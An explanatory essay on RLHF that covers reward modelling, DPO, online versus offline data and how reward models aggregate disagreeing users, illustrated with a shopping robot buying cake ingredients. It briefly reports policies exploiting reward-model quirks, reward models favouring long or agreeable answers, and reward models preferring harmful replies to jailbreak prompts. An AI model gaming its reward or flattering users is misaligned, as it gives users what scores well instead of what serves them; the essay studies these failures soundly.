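# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a way to represent diverse user goals, and how much data it needs

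## How does RLHF turn people's choices into something a model can pursue?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task many times, receives a number (the reward) for each attempt, and shifts towards the kinds of attempt that received higher rewards. An engineer usually writes the formula for that reward. In RLHF, people instead compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one in each, a second model learns to predict their picks, and its predictions supply the reward.

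RLHF became famous with ChatGPT. It is now one part of post-training, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists it alongside instruction fine-tuning, which teaches a model to answer a question rather than continue the text, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

No such check exists for much of what people want from an assistant. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that has to gather ingredients for a cake. One user wants a basic cake made with eggs, milk, sugar and flour. Another is allergic to gluten and needs different flour, and a third wants strawberries. A fourth might eat no dairy. A designer could write a rule for each of them, but the rules would fail for a fifth user who is baking for thirty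 children. Yet any of these people, if shown two full baskets, could probably pick the better one within seconds. RLHF relies on the fact that recognising a good result is easier than specifying one.

### From a choice to a score

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described how they built InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Their method became the standard one for language models. They started from GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word of internet text, and fine-tuned it on answers that contractors had written. Their models then generated several outputs for each prompt, and contractors ranked them. A ranking of four outputs contains six preference comparisons, each showing which of two outputs one person preferred.

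In the kitchen, the prompt might be "get me what I need for a cake". One basket has ordinary flour and milk, the other has gluten-free flour and oat milk, and a labeller picks one without giving a reason or a score. Labellers could score each basket instead, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores.

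A reward model turns many such picks into a number for each output. It is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score, $r(x,y)$, for output $y$ on prompt $x$. Getting from picks to scores takes an assumption about how scores show up in choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

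The left-hand side is the probability that a person picks $y_1$ over $y_2$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose the ordinary basket scores 1.0 and the gluten-free one 0.6. The difference is 0.4, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the ordinary basket is $\sigma(0.4)$, or about 60%. Scores of 11.0 and 10.6 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters.

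Training runs this backwards. The picks are known and the scores are not, so an optimiser adjusts the scores to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. That means minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $y_w$ is the output the person chose, $y_l$ the one they passed over, and $D$ the dataset of comparisons. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this loss to train a model that summarises Reddit posts.

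At the scores above, the loss is $-\log 0.60$, or 0.51, when someone picks the ordinary basket, and 0.91 when someone picks the gluten-free one. An ordinary pick widens the gap between the scores with a push of 0.40, and a gluten-free pick narrows it with a push of 0.60. Each push equals the amount by which the predicted probability of that pick fell short of 1. If six picks in ten go to the ordinary basket, the pushes cancel ($0.6 \times 0.40 = 0.4 \times 0.60$) and the gap settles at about 0.4, so the distance between the scores reflects how often people chose each basket.

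This arithmetic cannot distinguish a labeller who wavers from a population in which four people in ten avoid gluten. $r(x,y)$ also has no input for the user. The score can depend on an allergy if the prompt mentions it, but otherwise the same basket gets the same score whoever asked for it. Ouyang and colleagues, who hired 40 contractors, said they had mostly captured the preferences of their labellers and researchers, not a broader notion of human values.

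### From a score to a policy

The policy is the model being trained, and it assigns a probability to each possible output. It starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, and a second, frozen copy serves as the reference model. The policy generates a basket, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of outputs that score well. InstructGPT's developers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each update small.

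Left to itself this process goes wrong, because the reward model has learned from certain kinds of output and its scores elsewhere are guesses. Forty bags of sugar might score wonderfully if no labeller ever saw such a basket. So the objective includes a penalty for leaving the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \,\right]$$

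The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy makes an output five times as likely as the reference model does, the penalty for that output is $\beta \log 5$. The average of the log ratio over the policy's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps it near the outputs on which the reward model was trained.

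One can also write down the policy that maximises this objective exactly, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) did in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model produces only the two baskets, equally often. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy delivers the ordinary basket 60% of the time, as often as people chose it. With $\beta = 0.1$, a value Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the ratio becomes $e^4$, about 55 to 1, and the best policy delivers the ordinary basket 98% of the time, far more often than people chose it. The objective pushes the model towards this optimum, but actual training can stop well short of it, as Ziegler and colleagues found when they measured the gap.

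Rafailov, Sharma and Mitchell (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a policy can be trained without a separate reward model. Solving the equation above for the scores gives $r(x,y)$ as $\beta \log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where $\pi$ is the best policy for those scores. The prompt term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss leaves only the policy to train. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the chosen output against that of the rejected one, both relative to the reference model. It trains on existing comparisons and generates no new outputs.

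### Two meanings of "online"

People can finish making their choices before the policy starts training, which is called offline RLHF. In online RLHF, they keep comparing the current policy's outputs during training so that the reward model can be updated as the policy changes.

Researchers also use "online" in a different sense, for an assistant that infers one user's goal during use from that user's answers, words or actions. A robot that asks about allergies before it uses flour is online in this sense, even if its model's parameters never change. Interactive goal inference is a less confusing name. An assistant trained once on an old dataset can still do this, while a company could run online RLHF with hired labellers for months and ship an assistant that never asks its users anything.

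Offline RLHF uses human judgements collected beforehand, but it is still partly online if it has a separate reward model. The policy keeps generating new outputs throughout training, and the reward model scores them. Sun (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, therefore describes RLHF as an online method that runs on offline data.

### How RLHF began, and why it moved to fixed datasets

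RLHF can be done online, collecting human comparisons throughout training, as Christiano and colleagues did in a 2017 paper that later work often cites as the founding one. They trained policies to control simulated robots and play Atari games. While a policy trained, a person watched pairs of clips from its recent behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. The researchers kept refitting the reward model to all the choices made so far.

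"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used 700 human comparisons for each of eight robotics tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games. On the robotics tasks, the results came close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. The Atari results were mixed. The method matched or beat training on the true reward in some games, but with human labels it never got past the first level of Qbert. The more telling demonstrations had no true reward to compare with. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers themselves gave in under an hour. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800, and a driving policy learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. The benchmark curves with human labels each come from a single run, so they are better evidence that the method can work than of how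 reliably it works.

In the same paper, Christiano and colleagues tested an offline alternative, gathering all the comparisons at the start of training and using labels computed from the true reward in place of people's. The results were poor. On Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on indefinitely. Early comparisons cover only early behaviour, so the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the policy then pursued that part. They concluded that human feedback generally has to be gathered throughout training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) similarly defines the field as one in which a human in the loop defines the objective and continues to refine it.

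Language-model researchers moved away from online data collection largely for practical reasons. Ziegler and colleagues compared online and offline collection in 2019 and found that online collection gave better summaries but made no real difference on simpler style tasks. Because data collection, reward modelling and policy training were interleaved, a bug in any one of them broke the whole process, and it was hard to debug each part separately. Some of a careless labeller's choices might also have gone into the reward model before anyone noticed the problem. Ziegler and colleagues proposed working in batches instead.

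Stiennon and colleagues did so the following year. They sent large batches to labellers, retrained on everything collected so far, and repeated the process, though they describe the change as a move "entirely to the offline setting". The slower pace made it easier to train the labellers and monitor how often they agreed with the researchers. Ouyang and colleagues also took some comparisons from later policies, although most came from the models they had fine-tuned on written answers. Neither project was offline in the strict sense of using one dataset fixed before the policy trains.

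Cost pushed developers further in that direction. Asking a person about every response is usually infeasible, as Sun points out, so developers build a dataset once and train on it. The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes collecting data independently of the model's training as generally easier, largely because open preference datasets exist. A team that uses DPO with one of these datasets doesn't need to hire labellers.

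### The claim to test

Ma and colleagues write that offline methods such as RLHF can represent many kinds of goal but need large datasets, while online methods need little data but are tied to a particular task or domain. They cite the work of Ouyang and colleagues and of Stiennon and colleagues as examples of offline methods. Their example of an online method is a 2018 technique by Erdem Bıyık and Dorsa Sadigh, which they group with methods that learn a reward over features an engineer picked in advance. Their own system infers goals from conversation and aims to represent many kinds of goal with little data.

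In the cake example, preference training on a broad dataset could cover gluten, strawberries and dairy without anyone having listed them, but it would need many comparisons (InstructGPT's reward model used rankings on about 33,000 prompts). A feature-based method could learn one user's priorities from far fewer answers, but it would account for gluten only if the engineer had made it a feature.

But the methods in that comparison differ both in when they collect answers and in how much the designer built in beforehand. A method may need few answers because it collects them at the right moment, or because it has only four features to weigh. Christiano and colleagues collected their comparisons online, used neural networks instead of hand-picked features, and still needed hundreds or thousands of comparisons for each behaviour. So the claims that offline methods are flexible but data-heavy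 and that online methods are efficient but narrow both need testing, as does the assumption that timing makes the difference.

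## Why can one reward model serve so many different tasks?

An engineer who writes a reward by hand usually picks a few features of an outcome and adds them up with weights. For a delivery robot, the reward might be

$$r_w(y) = w_1\,\mathrm{speed}(y) + w_2\,\mathrm{distance}(y) + w_3\,\mathrm{price}(y)$$

When users can differ only in the weights they give to a fixed list of features, the system can represent only goals that depend on those features. Suppose a shopping robot scores baskets on their price, the number of items and how heavy they are. Two baskets that differ only in the kind of flour get the same score whatever the weights are. If gluten-free flour costs more, the weights that best fit the answers of a user with coeliac disease will favour high prices, and the robot may then buy her expensive sugar. Ma and colleagues raise this problem for methods that define a goal as a location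 on a map or as a trade-off between features, since both restrict which goals a system can learn.

A reward model takes the whole prompt and output as text, so it can give different scores to any two grocery baskets with different descriptions. Nobody has to define gluten as a feature for the model to take it into account. But the model can learn that preference only if the text shows the difference and raters have reacted to it or to something similar. If every basket in the dataset contained wheat flour, no comparison would directly show whether raters prefer baskets without gluten.

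### The prompt carries much of the goal

InstructGPT's reward model, a single network with 6 billion parameters, scored outputs for many kinds of request. About 46% of the prompts in its dataset asked for a piece of writing, 12% were open questions and 11% asked for ideas. The rest included chat, rewriting and summaries. One network could score all of these because the labellers judged each output against its own prompt. Ouyang and colleagues told them to infer what the prompt's writer wanted, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear.

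In one comparison, the shorter answer wins because the prompt asked for two sentences, and in another, the longer one wins because the prompt asked for a story. In both, the winner fits the request. A reward model trained on many such comparisons learns something closer to how to serve a stated request than to a list of goals. A user who types "a cake for thirty children, one of whom can't eat gluten" has stated her goal, so the reward model may be able to score shopping baskets for it even if no labeller ever judged that request.

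The reward model starts as a language model that learned facts such as what gluten is during pretraining, so the comparisons don't have to teach them. Some of the flexibility credited to preference data therefore comes from pretraining.

However, the loss doesn't force the reward model to use the prompt. Both outputs in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the model can reduce the loss by favouring any property that tends to win on most prompts, such as politeness or a tidy layout, whatever the user asked. If labellers preferred the more polite output for nine requests in ten, a model that always favoured politeness would be right 90% of the time. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that standard training widens the gap in reward between chosen and rejected outputs while overlooking the prompt, and that the reward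 model then generalises poorly to unfamiliar pairs. They propose splitting the reward into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that doesn't.

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case in mathematics, where deleting the question barely changed the scores that reward models gave to worked solutions. Using a reward model to pick the best of 16 solutions gave an average accuracy of 66.5% over four test sets with the question present and 66.1% with it deleted, compared with 64.4% without any picking. Substituting a different question changed the scores more, and changing the numbers in the question could change them even more, so the models did use the question to check for consistency. These models were trained on labels of correct and incorrect solutions rather than on preferences, and a worked solution often repeats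 much of the question, whereas a basket of groceries reveals less about the request that led to it. The result is a reason to test whether a reward model uses the prompt, but it doesn't show that preference-trained models ignore it.

### How far the skill transfers

The early evidence came from InstructGPT, for which Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of unfamiliar labellers with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for familiar ones, so they hadn't just memorised individual tastes. Two labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. But all the labellers belonged to one small team of contractors, and the prompts were of the same kind throughout, so this is evidence of transfer to similar new people rather than to new tasks.

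The InstructGPT paper offers weaker evidence for new tasks. More than 96% of the training data was in English and very little of it involved code, yet InstructGPT could write a short story in French and answer questions about a program. Ouyang and colleagues hand-picked these examples and did not measure how often the model succeeded. They noted that it often replied in English to instructions in other languages, and that its answer about the program wasn't quite correct. GPT-3 had also been trained on French and code before any human feedback, and could do some of these tasks with careful prompting. The feedback seems to have made the model more likely to treat a French sentence as an instruction.

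They also compared InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks written as instructions. Although each version trained on about a million examples, labellers preferred InstructGPT's outputs 78% of the time against the FLAN version and 79% against the T0 version. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this partly to the mix of tasks. The public collections lean towards classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

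Later researchers tested transfer between languages with a cleaner design. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained a reward model on ratings in one language and used it to improve a model that writes in another. They covered six languages for summaries and three for dialogue. For some language pairs, native or advanced speakers preferred the improved model's output more than 70% of the time. Averaged over all 30 pairs of different languages for summaries, an AI judge preferred it 58.8% of the time when the reward model picked the best of several candidates, where 50% would mean no gain. A reward model from another language sometimes worked better than one from the same language. Wu and colleagues suspect that the policy has a harder time exploiting a foreign reward model's quirks: if a Spanish reward model overrates certain Spanish words, a model writing in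 Turkish will rarely produce them. (The summary ratings were good-or-bad verdicts on single summaries, so only the dialogue half of the study used comparisons.)

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, likewise found that English reward models beat those trained in the target language by 3–4% on average on a multilingual benchmark. These are good results, but a change of language is a fairly easy test, because what makes a summary good in English mostly makes it good in Turkish too. A request with an unusual requirement is harder because it changes the standard for a good response.

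*RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), tests some of this. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased requests from real users. For most prompts, a reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing would get 25%. The best model at publication, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at picking the answer that addressed the request over ones that drifted off topic, but only 66.3% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". The other twenty models in the table of top models scored between 35% and 62% on precise instructions.

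*RMGAP* (2026) comes closest to directly testing whether reward models judge answers by the goal stated in the prompt. It takes answers to the same question in different styles and pairs each with a prompt written to suit it. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one with a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward model that always preferred one style would be right for one prompt and wrong for the other, so it should score around 50%. Three Skywork reward models scored between 64.7% and 70.0%, with the RewardBench 2 leader at 68.0%. These models therefore adjust to a stated preference, but they still choose the wrong answer about a third of the time.

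The same Skywork model came last of the ten reward models that Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*. They rewrote prompts from six benchmarks to make them harder and more varied, and generated several answers to each of 1,000 prompts. For each pair of reward models, they selected the ten cases where the two disagreed most, 450 in all, and had Claude Sonnet 4 decide which answer was better. The top reward model agreed with Claude in 91.6% of its cases and the Skywork model in 24.9%. Claude could agree with only one model in each case, so the ten agreement rates average almost exactly 50%. Because the test used only the strongest disagreements, and a single AI judge decided them all, the 24.9% doesn't mean the Skywork model would misjudge three quarters of ordinary prompts. Still, a reward model that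 comes first on one set of unfamiliar prompts and last on another hasn't learned a general skill of serving requests, or at least not one that a single benchmark can confirm.

A reward model can lose more accuracy when the responses change than when the prompts do. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports an experiment in which a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.3% when researchers translated the prompts, and to 65.7% when they randomly replaced some words in the responses. Accuracy also depends on the reward model's design. *GRAM* (2025) compared the usual kind, which outputs a score, with a generative kind, which writes its verdict as text. The usual kind did better on 1,000 familiar test cases, and the generative kind did better on 3,000 unfamiliar ones.

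Some developers don't rely on the reward model transferring to new prompts. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that prompts unfamiliar to the reward model often made RLHF unstable or caused training to collapse, so it used only prompts from the reward model's preference dataset. It also left out mathematics and competitive programming, where a program can check the answer more reliably. Larger reward models, with 72 billion parameters, handled unfamiliar outputs better. In practice, a reward model's range may be not much wider than the range of prompts its raters covered.

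### What comparisons leave out

Even on familiar prompts, no number of comparisons can fully determine a reward model's scores. Only the difference between two scores affects the predicted choice, so adding the same amount to every score for one prompt doesn't change the predictions.

Suppose the two baskets for a plain cake score 1.0 and 0.6, and two baskets for a strawberry cake score 5.0 and 4.6. The higher scores don't show that the strawberry user is better off, because scores of −3.0 and −3.4 for her baskets would fit the comparisons equally well. Perhaps neither basket contained strawberries and the labeller picked the less bad one.

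Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the ideal policy, because the policy chooses only among outputs for the same prompt. The constant matters when someone compares scores between prompts, for example to have a robot ask a question whenever its best basket scores below 2. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by labellers averaged zero, but they used one constant for the whole model rather than one for each prompt.

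In practice the offsets aren't arbitrary, since one network produces all the scores. *Poolwise* (2026) reports that for two reward models, a response scored higher with its own prompt than with alternative prompts 94% to 97% of the time, although the loss never compares scores between prompts. It also reports that responses written for longer prompts scored substantially differently from those written for shorter ones, even when all were scored under one generic prompt. A high score may therefore partly reflect the kind of response that a prompt attracts, and not only how well the response fits the prompt.

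Comparisons don't record the reasons for a choice. Suppose a labeller prefers a basket with strawberries and gluten-free flour to a basket with neither. They may have chosen it because of a gluten allergy or because they like strawberries, but the recorded choice is the same. Comparisons that vary one ingredient at a time could separate the two explanations, but the dataset may not contain them. Without them, the reward model may learn to reward features that merely correlate with being chosen. For example, *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models that overfit to long answers and an agreeable tone.

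To make the reward model take more account of the prompt, they trained a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the answer alone. They reasoned that an answer that serves a request should reveal what the request was. Adding this signal to reward-model training raised accuracy on the original RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%. The decoder by itself was no better than chance at picking the answer people preferred, so it seems to have added information about relevance rather than another judgment of quality. RewardBench isn't a clean measure of the gain, though. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), formatting gives away the correct solutions in the benchmark's mathematics section, because they put the final answer in a box while the incorrect ones put it after the words "# Answer".

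Finally, labellers rate an output before it has had any effect. A labeller chooses between two baskets without baking the cake or knowing whether a guest is allergic to nuts. If the chosen flour would make the cake sink, the comparison still counts in that basket's favour. Ouyang and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked labellers whether an output was "potentially harmful". Answering took too much speculation about how people would use the output, so they asked instead about things visible in the text, such as violent content or insults to a protected group.

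## What does a single reward model learn when users disagree?

The standard method treats disagreement as noise. Even when people choose differently because they want different things, training produces a single ranking.

Suppose the prompt is again "get me what I need for a cake", and labellers compare three baskets. Basket A has wheat flour, basket B has gluten-free flour, and basket C has only a packet of rice cakes. Six labellers in ten can eat anything and rank A over B over C. The other four can't eat gluten and rank B over C over A. Nobody wavers. The baskets then win these shares of their comparisons:

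| | against A | against B | against C | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wheat flour) | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B (gluten-free flour) | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C (rice cakes) | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

If the dataset samples the three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. B ranks first, and the scores imply that 58% of people would pick it over A, when only 40% do. No three scores can reproduce this table, so the fit is a compromise. Everyone prefers B to C, which raises B's score and therefore also its predicted result against A.

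### Training as a voting rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied "hidden context", their term for anything that affects a person's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as a labeller's allergy. They proved that, in general, Bradley–Terry training with hidden context ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is an output's average probability of beating another. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, uniformly random pairs and a reward model that can give every output any score.

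The reason is visible in the loss. At its minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, and this forces the predicted average win rate of every output $y$ to equal its actual one:

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big]$$

Here $z$ is a randomly drawn competitor. The right-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so the scores must be in the same order as the average win rates. For B, the two predicted win rates are 0.58 and 0.82, which average to 0.70, as in the table. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the identity to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. The voting rule is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in the 18th century.

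B is a reasonable basket to deliver if the robot knows nothing about the user, because everyone gets their first or second choice, whereas A would give four people in ten something they can't eat. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda rule tends to favour broadly acceptable outputs over polarising ones. Its critics object that, for the same reason, it favours bland outputs over distinctive ones.

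B's win depends on the rice cakes (C), which nobody ranks first. Without them, A beats B by 60 to 40. A also comes first if rice cakes make up fewer than one in five of the baskets drawn for comparison, or if the dataset has four nearly identical versions of A and one copy each of B and C. Users' preferences are the same in all these cases. Language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the number of versions in a dataset can be an accident of sampling. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to outputs that have many similar ones in the dataset, but someone still has to decide which outputs count as similar.

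Developers also often replace several people's votes on a pair with the majority choice before training. In the example, A would then win, because a majority prefers it to each of the other two baskets. This is a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by how many majority contests they win. Replacing votes this way looks like data cleaning, but it can change which users the model serves.

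Labellers can also manipulate the Borda count by misreporting their preferences. If the six who can eat anything pretended to prefer rice cakes to gluten-free flour, the averages would become 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, so wheat would win.

Real reward models can't score each output independently, because they use the same parameters to score all of them. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that a reward model restricted in this way can rank one output above another that every labeller prefers. The Borda result therefore describes the optimum of the loss when scores are unrestricted, which an actual reward model may not reach.

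### When a minority has more at stake

A comparison records which output someone prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This slightly improves the answers for most users but badly hurts the students who need the grant to afford college.

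If people could report their benefit on a common scale, a model trained to predict those reports would learn the average benefit across everyone and might favour mentioning the grant. Comparisons don't contain enough information to learn this average reliably. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that for any method that turns comparisons into a single set of scores, there is some population for which it doesn't rank the outputs by average benefit, even with unlimited comparisons.

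The paper also proves that standard training does rank outputs by average utility if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every output, independently for each. Random slips by tired labellers might meet this condition, but an allergy doesn't, because it affects only the baskets that contain wheat.

Putting missing context, such as an allergy, in the prompt works well when users know what matters. But a student who has never heard of the Pell Grant has no reason to mention her parents' income, so the chatbot would have to ask. Reward models also use stated preferences imperfectly, as the RMGAP results showed.

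### Detecting hidden context

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each output a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, the model learns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each output, and predicts choices with

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A second version learns probabilities for a fixed list of score values. The spread represents differences in how people judge the output, so more data won't necessarily shrink it.

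Reward distributions can describe the three baskets almost exactly. If A has a wide distribution with a slightly higher mean than the others, and B and C have narrow ones with B just above C, then A wins about 60% of its comparisons with either of them, and B nearly always beats C. A's wide distribution shows that users disagree about it. A cautious developer could rank outputs by the low end of their distributions, which would put B first.

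Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a dataset in which labellers had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward model's input didn't include the standard used. They measured $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the outputs themselves explain. The mean-and-spread version gave 0.89 on the helpfulness half, 0.77 on the harmlessness half and 0.53 on the two combined. The other version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Since the same value, 0.53, came from mixed standards in one version and harmlessness alone in the other, $r^2$ is only informative when compared within a version.

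They also tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. Ranking answers by the bottom 1% of their score distributions reduced this to 13.4% in the better version, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. This ranking method was responsible for the improvement, since the same model without it preferred the harmful answer for 32.1% of the prompts.

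The method detects that something is missing but doesn't identify what. Random errors, conflicting instructions and differences in values can all widen a distribution, so someone has to read the examples to find out which is the cause.

### How much disagreement is error?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, read such examples. They obtained the individual votes behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which had previously released only combined labels. Four people had judged each pair in MultiPref and three to five had done so in HelpSteer2. After setting aside pairs on which people expressed only ties or slight preferences, they found that labellers disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389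 for HelpSteer2. (The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers isn't comparable, because that raw rate includes agreement by luck.)

The researchers then sorted a sample of the disagreements by cause, allowing several causes for each:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
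| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Error causes some of the disagreement, mostly because labellers miss a mistake or weigh it differently, but it isn't the main cause. Three of the researchers assigned these causes to 50 examples from each dataset and agreed with each other only moderately, so the percentages are rough. The disagreements caused by unclear requests support fixing the problem in the prompt. Many of the disagreements over length would also go away if users said how much they wanted to read.

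Reward models' scores barely reflect disagreement among labellers. A Skywork reward model gave the response it scored higher an average 84% chance of being preferred when labellers agreed, and 76% when most of them had called the pair a tie. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favoured one response about as strongly on pairs that split the labellers as on pairs they agreed on, even when training included every individual vote. A policy trained on such scores is therefore pushed towards one answer about as strongly when people are divided as when they are unanimous.

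### When the options are too alike

Data collection can also leave out disagreement before anyone rates a response. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) was designed to record more of it. Its 1,500 participants included samples matched to the British and American censuses, and each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it. The project sought out controversial topics and gave participants no guidelines on what counts as a good response.

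A varied group of raters also needs varied responses to choose from. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips, and chose from four responses to each. One response came from a Llama model, and the researchers had curated the other three to reflect different values. On most prompts, the contrast was either between traditional and secular values or between security and self-expression. For example, one reply to someone grieving might offer religious comfort and another secular comfort.

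People in every country varied widely, with many near the middle, but the English responses of the 21 language models tested clustered at the secular, self-expressive end. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the range of the models' scores. That is a large gap on ordinary requests, though it doesn't mean that the other 59% dislike the models' answers. People chose among deliberately contrasting options, while the models wrote freely and an AI judge with 80–91% accuracy classified their responses.

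It affects the preference data because developers usually draw the candidate responses from models like these. In 60–80% of cases, four responses sampled from one model included no traditional response, or none that emphasised security. Four standard ways of adapting a model, including DPO, struggled to learn those preferences from PRISM's responses, which came from 21 different models. Asking a single model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60% on average, and the share with a security-minded one from 30% to 53%. Zhang and colleagues used this technique to build the Community Alignment dataset.

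Preference training can narrow a model's outputs further. In the earlier example with two baskets, training with a weak penalty turned a 60% preference into a policy that delivered the same basket 98% of the time. Halpern and colleagues call this preference collapse, and warn that stronger optimisation can concentrate a model on a few highly rated outputs even when the reward supports more variety. It is unclear how much of the narrowness in the 21 models comes from this, because the survey compared released models with people and not with their own earlier versions.

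### Putting the worst-off group first

A developer could choose a different rule on purpose. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, begin with what they call an impossibility result for single-reward RLHF. They assume that the population consists of distinct groups and that each group's reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. For a group $u$, they compare the policy that RLHF produces with one trained for that group alone, and show that the group's loss is at least

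$$c \cdot \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{\beta^2}$$

where $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the data, $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its choices are, and $c$ depends on the features and the policy. The result requires $\epsilon$ to be positive. Small, unusual groups lose most.

"Impossibility" is a strong word for this. If two groups want different responses to the same prompt, no single policy can be ideal for both, however many reward models the developer trains. The developer can still choose how to divide the loss between them.

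MaxMin-RLHF divides it by maximising the reward of the worst-off group:

$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

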